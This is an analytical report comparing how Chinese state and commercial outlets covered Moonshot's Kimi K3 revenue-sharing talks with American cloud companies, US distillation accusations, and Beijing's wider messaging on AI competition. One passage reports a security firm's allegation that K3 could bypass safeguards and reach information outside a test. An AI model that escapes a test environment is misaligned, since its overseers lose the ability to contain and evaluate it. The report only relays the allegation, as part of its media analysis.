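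Near the beginning, Niu comes close to the rift claim. He points out that the United States had been tightening controls on AI chips a few months earlier, and that its three biggest clouds were now discussing how to share money with a Chinese AI company. But he does not conclude that the market has proved Washington wrong. Later he treats American regulation as leverage for the clouds, which could tell Moonshot that a deal might bring a security review or new export controls, and ask for a lower price because of the risk.

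By Niu's account, pressure from Washington could save Microsoft money if it signs. Global Times had presented political pressure and commercial interest as opposing forces, but Niu's argument implies that a company could publicly oppose restrictions while benefiting from the threat of them. He gives no evidence that any of the cloud companies tried this. He also does not mention the distillation charge or the threatened blacklisting of Moonshot, both of which would have strengthened his argument.

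Niu is also the most direct about Moonshot's motives. He argues that the talks with American cloud companies, whatever their outcome, gave Moonshot a story of global growth to tell investors before its share sale. That is a good reason to be careful with anonymous reports about the terms, but it doesn't show that Moonshot was behind the leak, and Niu doesn't suggest that it was.

The business articles also have a patriotic side. Tencent's headline calls the payment rent, Niu calls it a tax, and China News Weekly ends by calling it a toll. In each case, American companies pay a Chinese one. Niu makes the appeal explicit at the end, writing that Chinese companies used to pay American ones for patents, licences and cloud services, and that this is starting to reverse. Global Times was pleased to see the American government at odds with its own companies, while Niu was pleased that those companies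 might pay Moonshot.

### Two American tables

The Chinese-language article closest to the rift claim came from Zimubang, a commercial publication about technology companies. Phoenix's site carried it at 4:05 p.m. on August 31, the same day as the Global Times article. The headline means roughly "Is Kimi 'entering the pass' too?" The phrase can refer to clearing customs. It also recalls the Manchu armies that came through a pass in the Great Wall in 1644 and went on to rule China, and Chinese nationalists online have used it as a metaphor for breaking into an American-led world order.

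Zimubang begins by picturing Moonshot at two American tables, a policy table where officials are discussing how to restrict it and a business table where technology giants are negotiating with it. The article describes Bessent's threat and both of Kratsios's charges, including the one about Nvidia's GB300 servers. Like Reuters, it presents Moonshot as Bessent's particular target. It reports that the company denied "the related accusations" in general.

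Zimubang leaves the policy table after a few lines and never says which table is closer to the truth, though a Global Times editor could have used the two to illustrate the rift. It mainly asks why a company that has already released its weights should get 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn, and concludes that K3 would have to bring the clouds enough customers and usage to be worth the price. It also warns that no cloud had agreed to anything and that a conclusion would be premature. It ends more hopefully, saying that if the three clouds accept a revenue share, even one below 30%, Chinese models will have moved on to dividing the money.

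Zimubang also reports that in February 2025 IBM offered its business customers two smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1. In August 2026, it adds, IBM signed a $240 million agreement to build computing clusters on IBM's cloud with Together AI, whose catalogue included DeepSeek, Kimi and MiniMax models. Zimubang therefore treats Chinese models' entry into the American market as an earlier stage.

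The article describes mutual dependence. Chinese companies such as ByteDance and the clothing seller Shein need American clouds for their business abroad, and American cloud providers want a wide choice of capable, inexpensive models. This account fits the K3 talks better than a contest between Washington and the market does, because it explains both why Moonshot would accept an American host despite the accusations and why an American host would consider Moonshot.

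### The outlets missing from the comparison

Several of China's most important news organisations are missing from this comparison. Searches naming the Chinese-language Global Times site Huanqiu, the nationalist news site Guancha, CGTN or the English-language newspaper China Daily found no report on the talks from any of them. The China Daily items they returned were from July, including the editorial *Kimi K3 moment should prompt some to rethink AI's future* (2026), published five weeks before the talks became public.

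General searches in Chinese and English also found nothing from Xinhua or the state broadcaster CCTV. This is weaker evidence, because the searches did not include either outlet's name and could easily have missed a short item. Search engines also cover Chinese television and posts on the messaging service WeChat poorly, so any of these outlets may have reported the talks.

### Is the rift claim meant for foreign readers?

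The table compares Global Times with the six mainland articles in Chinese.

| Outlet and date | Who runs it | Main question | Sources besides Reuters | American accusations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT之家, August 26 | Private company | What are the terms? | Its own earlier report on Chinasoft | Omitted |
| Phoenix, August 26 | Company with a partly state-owned parent | How will the two sides split the money? | None named | Blacklist threat, distillation and Moonshot's denial |
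| Tencent, August 31 | Private company that has invested in Moonshot | Can open models earn lasting income abroad? | Hosts' announcements and model licences | Omitted |
| Zimubang, August 31 | Private publication | Why should an open-weight model earn 30%? | K3's licence and a Chinasoft announcement | Blacklist threat, distillation, chips and a denial |
| Global Times, August 31 | Communist Party | What do the talks reveal about Washington? | Tian, Liu, unnamed analysts and the Foreign Ministry | Blacklist threat, theft, chips and several rebuttals |
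| China News Weekly, September 1 | State news agency | Who needs whom more? | Guo Tao and K3's licence | Omitted |
| Niu in TMTPost, September 2 | Private site, outside columnist | Can Moonshot make the clouds pay? | K3's licence and earlier AI deals | Omitted, apart from general chip controls |

Five of the six Chinese-language articles are mainly about payment, and the sixth is a neutral summary. None says that the talks discredit Washington's account of Chinese AI. The rift claim appears only in the Global Times article, its English repost and the Spanish translation on China.org.cn. All three are in foreign languages and on state-run sites, which could mean that Beijing told foreigners a different story from the one it told people at home, but is not enough to show this.

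The three versions are really one article, since Global Times made the editorial decision and two other state sites reused its text. The reposts spread the claim to more readers, but they are thin evidence that English-language state media in general preferred it. The Spanish version also makes "English-language" slightly too narrow a description.

China News Weekly doesn't fit a simple division between state and commercial media. Yicai is another exception. On September 21, just after these articles, Lü reported in Yicai that Amazon had added K3. Yicai belongs to the state-owned Shanghai Media Group, but Lü wrote only about the business arrangement, adding that Alibaba's cloud had made a similar deal with Moonshot. If a Chinese host was paying on comparable terms, the revenue share was a general way of charging for K3 and had no special connection with American politics.

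Subject matter probably explains the difference better than ownership does. Investors, programmers and technology workers read Tencent's news desk and Yicai, and many would care how Moonshot planned to make money before its share sale. Global Times' English edition is for foreigners who follow China's relations with the United States. Chinese readers had also heard the accusations in July, so an editor might reasonably have thought an article about contracts didn't need to repeat them.

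Regulation may also have mattered. Under rules in force since 2017, only established news organisations and companies they control may do original online reporting on politics and foreign affairs. Private sites have more freedom when they write about companies and products, which gives them a reason to focus on the price. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zimubang described the accusations in detail, while China News Weekly, which had much less to fear from the rules, left them out.

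State media presented the argument about a rift between American business and Washington to readers in China as well as foreigners. Huanqiu had published a version of it before the talks, in its July report on the American start-ups' appeal.

Six articles from eight days are too few to show how Chinese media as a whole covered the talks. They are also not fully independent, because all of them rely on Reuters for the negotiations and Niu seems to have borrowed from Tencent. None is a political article from a Chinese-language party newspaper, which would best test whether language made the difference. If Huanqiu ran even one report using the talks to attack Washington's account of Chinese AI, the apparent difference between coverage for foreign and domestic readers would largely disappear.

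## How did the episode fit Beijing's wider case about AI competition?

Global Times fitted the cloud talks into an argument that Chinese officials and state media had been making since mid-July. They said that China had developed its AI through its own efforts and shared it with the world, that Washington complained because Chinese models threatened American companies' profits, and that any restrictions would hurt the United States itself. The talks supported some parts of this argument much better than others.

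### Before the accusations

Beijing was already defending open Chinese models on July 16, the day Moonshot announced K3. The state broadcaster CCTV asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian about a claim in The Economist that China's open-source AI was a trap. Lin answered that AI should be open and inclusive and that China opposed "conducting technological blockade", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026* (2026).

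President Xi Jinping argued for openness the next day at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He also made practical offers to developing countries, including 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years, according to the Foreign Ministry's July 17 briefing. On July 18 Liu Bin, an assistant foreign minister, told the conference that some countries were stirring up a fuss about distillation, which he called wrong and counterproductive. Liu did not name the United States, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), which relayed his remarks from Bloomberg. Beijing had therefore responded to the distillation charge four days before Kratsios made it against Moonshot over K3 on behalf of the White House.

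On July 20 a reporter from The Paper, a state-owned news site in Shanghai, asked Lin about the view that China's open-source AI was "breaking Western technological monopoly". The Foreign Ministry's transcript shows that Lin praised the conference at length but did not repeat the phrase. A question like this puts a blunt claim into an official document without the ministry having to endorse it.

China Daily, an English-language newspaper run by the Communist Party's Publicity Department, was blunter in an editorial that evening. It claimed that executives at the leading American closed-model companies wanted Washington to create "regulatory risk" around Chinese models. The newspaper called this "regulatory capture" (regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control) "dressed up as 'national security'".

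China Daily's main evidence was a post in which Dean Ball of OpenAI urged the administration to discourage the use of Chinese open-weight models by creating fear, uncertainty and doubt through "soft law", official guidance that stops short of a ban. The post is good evidence that one strategist at an American lab wanted the government to frighten customers away from competing products. China Daily attributed such ideas to "executives" at the closed labs, meaning OpenAI and Anthropic, but quoted nobody else who held them.

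The China Daily editorial also said that American companies decide who may use their closed models and at what price, while the Chinese open-weight approach is "more inclusive". It said anyone with enough computing power would soon be able to run K3 without paying for each token, and called this unimaginable for the American companies. The claim about payment is true for most users, but by late August Moonshot was asking the big American clouds for a share of what they would earn from selling K3.

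### Lin Jian's answer to the White House

On July 23, the French news agency AFP asked Lin about the White House's claim that Moonshot had covertly copied an American model. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 23, 2026* (2026), he attributed Chinese AI to "greater self-reliance and strength in science and technology" and to China's vision of "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit". He said that all countries should develop AI for good and that China opposed "politicizing and instrumentalizing trade and tech issues", which he said would hold back AI everywhere and serve no one's interests.

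Lin did not mention Moonshot, Fable or distillation, or say that the accusation was false. He also did not mention Nvidia chips, which AFP had not asked about. In August, Global Times repeated most of his answer accurately but introduced it with the words "Addressing relevant US allegations". The newspaper had just described both charges, so a reader could easily take Lin's general statement for a rebuttal of both. The word "groundless" came from the newspaper's unnamed analysts, not from Lin.

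Lin's Chinese wording, which Phoenix printed the same day, is more formulaic than the translation. 高水平科技自立自强, roughly "high-level self-reliance and self-strengthening in science and technology", is a standard party phrase for reducing China's dependence on foreign technology. He used it in the same sentence as the phrase about shared benefit, taking credit for both independence and openness.

A day later, Lin was conciliatory. After Trump said that the two countries' leaders would discuss AI, Lin replied that China was willing to work with the United States to carry out what the leaders had agreed, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus* (2026). Xi and Trump were due to meet in September, so the ministry probably had good reason to leave the harsher language to newspapers.

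### Containment

In *Kimi K3 under fire, part 2*, Levi Li (2026) reported for the Taiwanese technology publication DIGITIMES that Chinese officials, state-backed media and policy commentators saw the scrutiny of K3 as part of a broader American effort to contain China's rise in open-weight AI. On this view, the theft charge was a pretext.

Global Times made this argument on July 21, before Kratsios posted, in response to an Axios report about a possible ban on Chinese models. Experts quoted in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) said Washington feared losing its "technological hegemony". They predicted that restrictions would expose weaknesses in the American AI industry without stopping China's progress. Zhang also repeated Axios' point that American companies increasingly used Chinese models because they were cheaper and about as good. The August article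 therefore added a possible business deal to an argument the newspaper was already making.

Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), the Ministry of Science and Technology's newspaper, made the case to readers in China. Its commentary *美政客炒作Kimi K3蒸馏Fable很外行* (2026) (roughly, "US politicians hyping the claim that Kimi K3 distilled Fable are amateurs") argues that Washington follows a familiar routine in which it poses as the victim by complaining of stolen intellectual property and then imposes sanctions.

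The commentator argued that K3 was original by comparing distillation to copying homework, which doesn't earn good grades, and by citing two American experts. Nathan Lambert, who had met some of Moonshot's core researchers in China, said that K3's quality did not surprise him. Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, said that Moonshot had built an original architecture from scratch rather than a compressed imitation of other models.

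Hsu's point has the same weakness as Moonshot's denial, since an original architecture does not rule out training on another model's answers. The commentary does not mention the alleged use of Nvidia chips.

Similar arguments appeared outside state media. *US aims to dominate AI but China's open-source approach is unstoppable* (2026), an editorial in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, dismissed "tired accusations" and attributed them to fear of China's progress. Alibaba, which has owned the newspaper since 2016, is also an investor in Moonshot. The editors may simply have agreed with Beijing on this subject, but their owner also stood to gain if Moonshot did well.

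### What did the cloud talks add?

| Argument | Who made it in July | Support from the cloud talks |
|---|---|---|
| China's progress is self-reliant | Lin, Science and Technology Daily | Little: Moonshot wanted American companies to run and sell K3 |
| Openness serves everyone | Xi, China Daily, Global Times | Some: more Americans could use K3, though large hosts would have to pay |
| US accusations protect closed-source companies' profits | China Daily | Very little: a business deal cannot show why officials made an accusation |
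| Controls hurt Americans | Global Times' experts | The most: sanctions could cost the clouds a product they were considering |

The talks fit the last argument best because the victims were large, familiar American companies. Global Times had previously used start-ups as its examples, which few foreign readers would know. The likely damage was still modest, since the cloud companies had plenty of other models to sell.

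The claim about closed-source profits had become harder to defend by August 31. Anthropic had publicly opposed a ban and OpenAI had signed a letter in favour of open weights, but Global Times repeated the claim without acknowledging either position. The cloud companies also profit from closed models. Google makes its own, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and Anthropic. The cloud companies' interest in K3 suggests that American companies' profits did not all depend on keeping it out.

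The episode fit least well with Beijing's emphasis on self-reliance. Moonshot was short of computers and wanted the American clouds to supply them as well as customers. Its later plan to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia also suggests that it still wanted American hardware. Seeking foreign customers alone would not have contradicted self-reliance, since a country can develop a product by itself and then export it.

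State media had a better example to support Lin's claim of self-reliance. DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 secures Day 0 support from Alibaba Cloud* (2026) reported that Alibaba's cloud and Huawei's Ascend, a family of Chinese AI chips, supported K3 as soon as Moonshot released the weights. This is evidence of a Chinese alternative for running the model, although running a model on Chinese chips is easier than training one on them. Global Times did not mention Huawei in its August article. A Huawei story, however, could not have shown American companies at odds with their government.

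State media's choice of sources creates a similar tension. They dismissed American officials as biased, but cited American testers, experts and finally cloud companies to prove K3's quality. This is sensible persuasion, because a sceptical foreign reader will trust Lambert's view of K3 more readily than Moonshot's. But it also uses American approval to measure a success that Lin had credited to self-reliance.

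In July, Beijing was reportedly considering limits of its own on foreign access. If it had applied them to K3, it might have stopped the deal that Global Times was celebrating.

### Doubts inside China

Chinese officials embraced K3 as evidence of home-grown innovation, but some of the country's developers and technology commentators were "far less convinced", according to Levi Li's *Kimi K3 under fire, part 3* (2026). Several Chinese articles from the launch week accepted that K3 was very capable but complained about the experience of using and paying for it.

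The headline of Lei Jing's July 18 article, *实测Kimi K3：强得意外，慢得着急* (2026), translates roughly as "Kimi K3 tested: surprisingly strong, frustratingly slow". Three days later the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) published a harsher piece, *Kimi刚登顶，就跟Anthropic学坏了* (2026) (roughly, "Kimi has only just reached the top and is already learning bad habits from Anthropic"). It describes a model that keeps revising nearly finished work, using up tokens in the process. Users complained that even the most expensive plan, at 699 yuan (about $100), could not support heavy use.

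Huxiu and China Daily drew opposite conclusions from the same prices. China Daily cited K3's token prices as proof that China had reached the frontier at a third to a fifth of the cost of comparable American models. Huxiu compared those prices with what Moonshot had charged for its previous model and concluded that Chinese models were no longer cheap either. It also pointed out that the average task cost nearly as much on K3 as on GPT-5.6 Sol, a comparison China Daily left out.

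The editorial's complaint about American "gatekeepers" was also badly timed. Moonshot had stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions the day before because it lacked computing power. It had then planned to split its membership into separate plans for general use and programming, and users objected that they would have to pay twice for what one plan had covered. On July 20, the day of the editorial, Moonshot admitted that it had explained the change badly. *Kimi K3其实"贱卖"了* (2026; roughly, "Kimi K3 is actually being sold too cheaply") recounts these events and sympathetically calls the shortage a "sweet burden" for a company that had joined the world's leaders.

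State media presented K3 as a national success, but some of the first companies to suffer from it were Chinese. Shares in Zhipu, one of Moonshot's Chinese competitors, fell 28.49% on the day of K3's launch and another 19.56% on July 20, according to *Kimi K3发布后，最慌的不是英伟达* (2026) (roughly, "After Kimi K3's release, Nvidia isn't the one panicking most"). MiniMax, another Chinese developer, lost 15.62% on launch day. The article suggested that investors had realised any company's lead might be shorter than they had assumed. Moonshot faced the same risk, since it was preparing to sell its own shares on the strength of a lead that a competitor could soon end.

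These doubts weaken the picture of an open, inexpensive model that serves everyone. Global Times mentioned neither the price rise nor the shortage of computing power in its August article. The doubts do not support the American accusations or show that the business was failing. Huxiu reports that Moonshot's annualised revenue had passed $300 million by mid-June, up from $100 million in March, with more than 70% of it from companies paying to use its models.

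### What happened to the rift claim?

State media had accused Washington of contradicting itself before the cloud talks became public. On August 6, China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) discussed a voluntary framework that American officials and AI companies were completing. The US government would not test Chinese open-weight models under the framework, and China Daily argued that this left American companies free to use and distill them. The newspaper called the omission an "implicit admission" that these models had become too important to ignore.

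The exemption is weak evidence for that conclusion, since officials might have chosen it for practical reasons. The headline's comparison, "blame China but distill its models", also ignores permission. Moonshot publishes K3's weights for others to build on, whereas Kratsios had complained of covert distillation. Still, the editorial anticipated the August 31 article. China Daily found a contradiction within government policy, and Global Times later found one between the government and the market.

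On September 1, the day after the rift article, Global Times published a long investigation with a different emphasis, *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (Gao and Huang, 2026). In it, Wang Shouyang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two colleagues said Washington was in a period of "strategic ambivalence". They said it wanted to block Chinese models but feared that a full ban would be hard to enforce and would anger American industry. They thought it was therefore trying to create a "chilling effect", using security reports and regulatory uncertainty to lead companies to avoid the models voluntarily.

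This is hard to reconcile with the rift claim, because if companies can be frightened off so easily, the market is not moving ahead regardless of Washington. Both articles could be right about different companies, since Amazon has enough lawyers to accept a risk that might deter a hospital or a small bank. But the investigation better explains how official pressure works, because it accounts for the way threats can change what businesses do without becoming law.

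Gao and Huang also mentioned a security issue that the rift article had left out, a security firm's allegation that K3 could bypass safeguards and reach information outside a test. Wang's team described the use of such tests to produce public risk reports as "a typical tactic for manufacturing a chilling effect". A test can serve a political purpose and still find a real flaw, so the motive doesn't show whether K3 is safe.

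Dean Ball reappeared in the investigation as "a former top White House AI adviser", whereas China Daily had introduced him as OpenAI's head of strategic futures. His post looks like evidence of government thinking under the first description and corporate lobbying under the second.

China's official line shifted again on September 9, after the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese firms of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Foreign Ministry called the claims "unfounded accusations and smears", according to Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The denial was much more direct than the one Lin had given in July.

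The Commerce Ministry defended distillation itself. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a ministry spokesperson called it a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. The spokesperson also promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. In July, Moonshot and Science and Technology Daily had argued that K3 was not a distilled copy, whereas the ministry's argument would defend a Chinese company even if it had distilled an American model. But Kratsios had objected only to covert distillation, so calling the technique normal does not answer his objection.

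The rift claim seems to have faded after the first days of September. Amazon apparently added K3 later that month, which was much stronger evidence for the claim than the early talks had been. State media do not appear to have used Amazon's decision to revive the claim in any prominent article, although a short item would be easy to miss. Complaints about hegemony and double standards lasted longer because they did not depend on a particular deal.

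The November rule on remote access to chips gave Chinese commentators another opportunity to accuse the US of containment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. No response from Chinese officials or state media linking the rule to K3 or the cloud talks seems to have attracted notice.

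Diplomacy may be one reason. The administration issued the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi for the third time that year during a fragile trade truce (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). It was also hard to criticise the rule on Moonshot's behalf without weakening Lin's July claim, because complaining that Moonshot had lost access to Nvidia chips would have meant admitting that it still wanted them.

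### Does coverage like this persuade people?

State media's arguments about K3 reached readers beyond their own sites. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reposted Global Times' July 21 article a day later, in *Reported US Push Against Chinese AI Reflects Anxiety* (2026). The repost doesn't show how many people read the argument or changed their minds.

Research on Chinese state media messages in general suggests that they can persuade people. Mattingly and colleagues (2024), in *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience That the "China Model" Is Superior*, ran a randomised experiment with more than 6,000 people in 19 countries. Some participants saw real messages from Chinese state media, and others saw messages from the American government. Among those who saw the Chinese messages, 54% preferred China's political model to the American one, compared with about 16% of the comparison group.

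That is a very large effect, but participants in an experiment pay attention to what researchers show them, and someone scrolling past a Global Times headline may not. The experiment's messages promoted China's record of growth, stability and competent government, while the August article was mostly about American companies and their disagreement with Washington. A reader could accept that the companies and Washington disagree without coming to prefer China's political system.

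In *Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?*, Zeng, Chan and Schäfer (2022) found that People's Daily Online and WeChat articles were mostly optimistic about AI, concentrated on its economic benefits and included little criticism. The enthusiasm for K3 therefore looks ordinary for Chinese coverage. But they studied Chinese-language material from years before K3, and Global Times wrote the rift article in English for foreigners. Nobody appears to have tested whether that article changed any reader's view of Moonshot or American policy.
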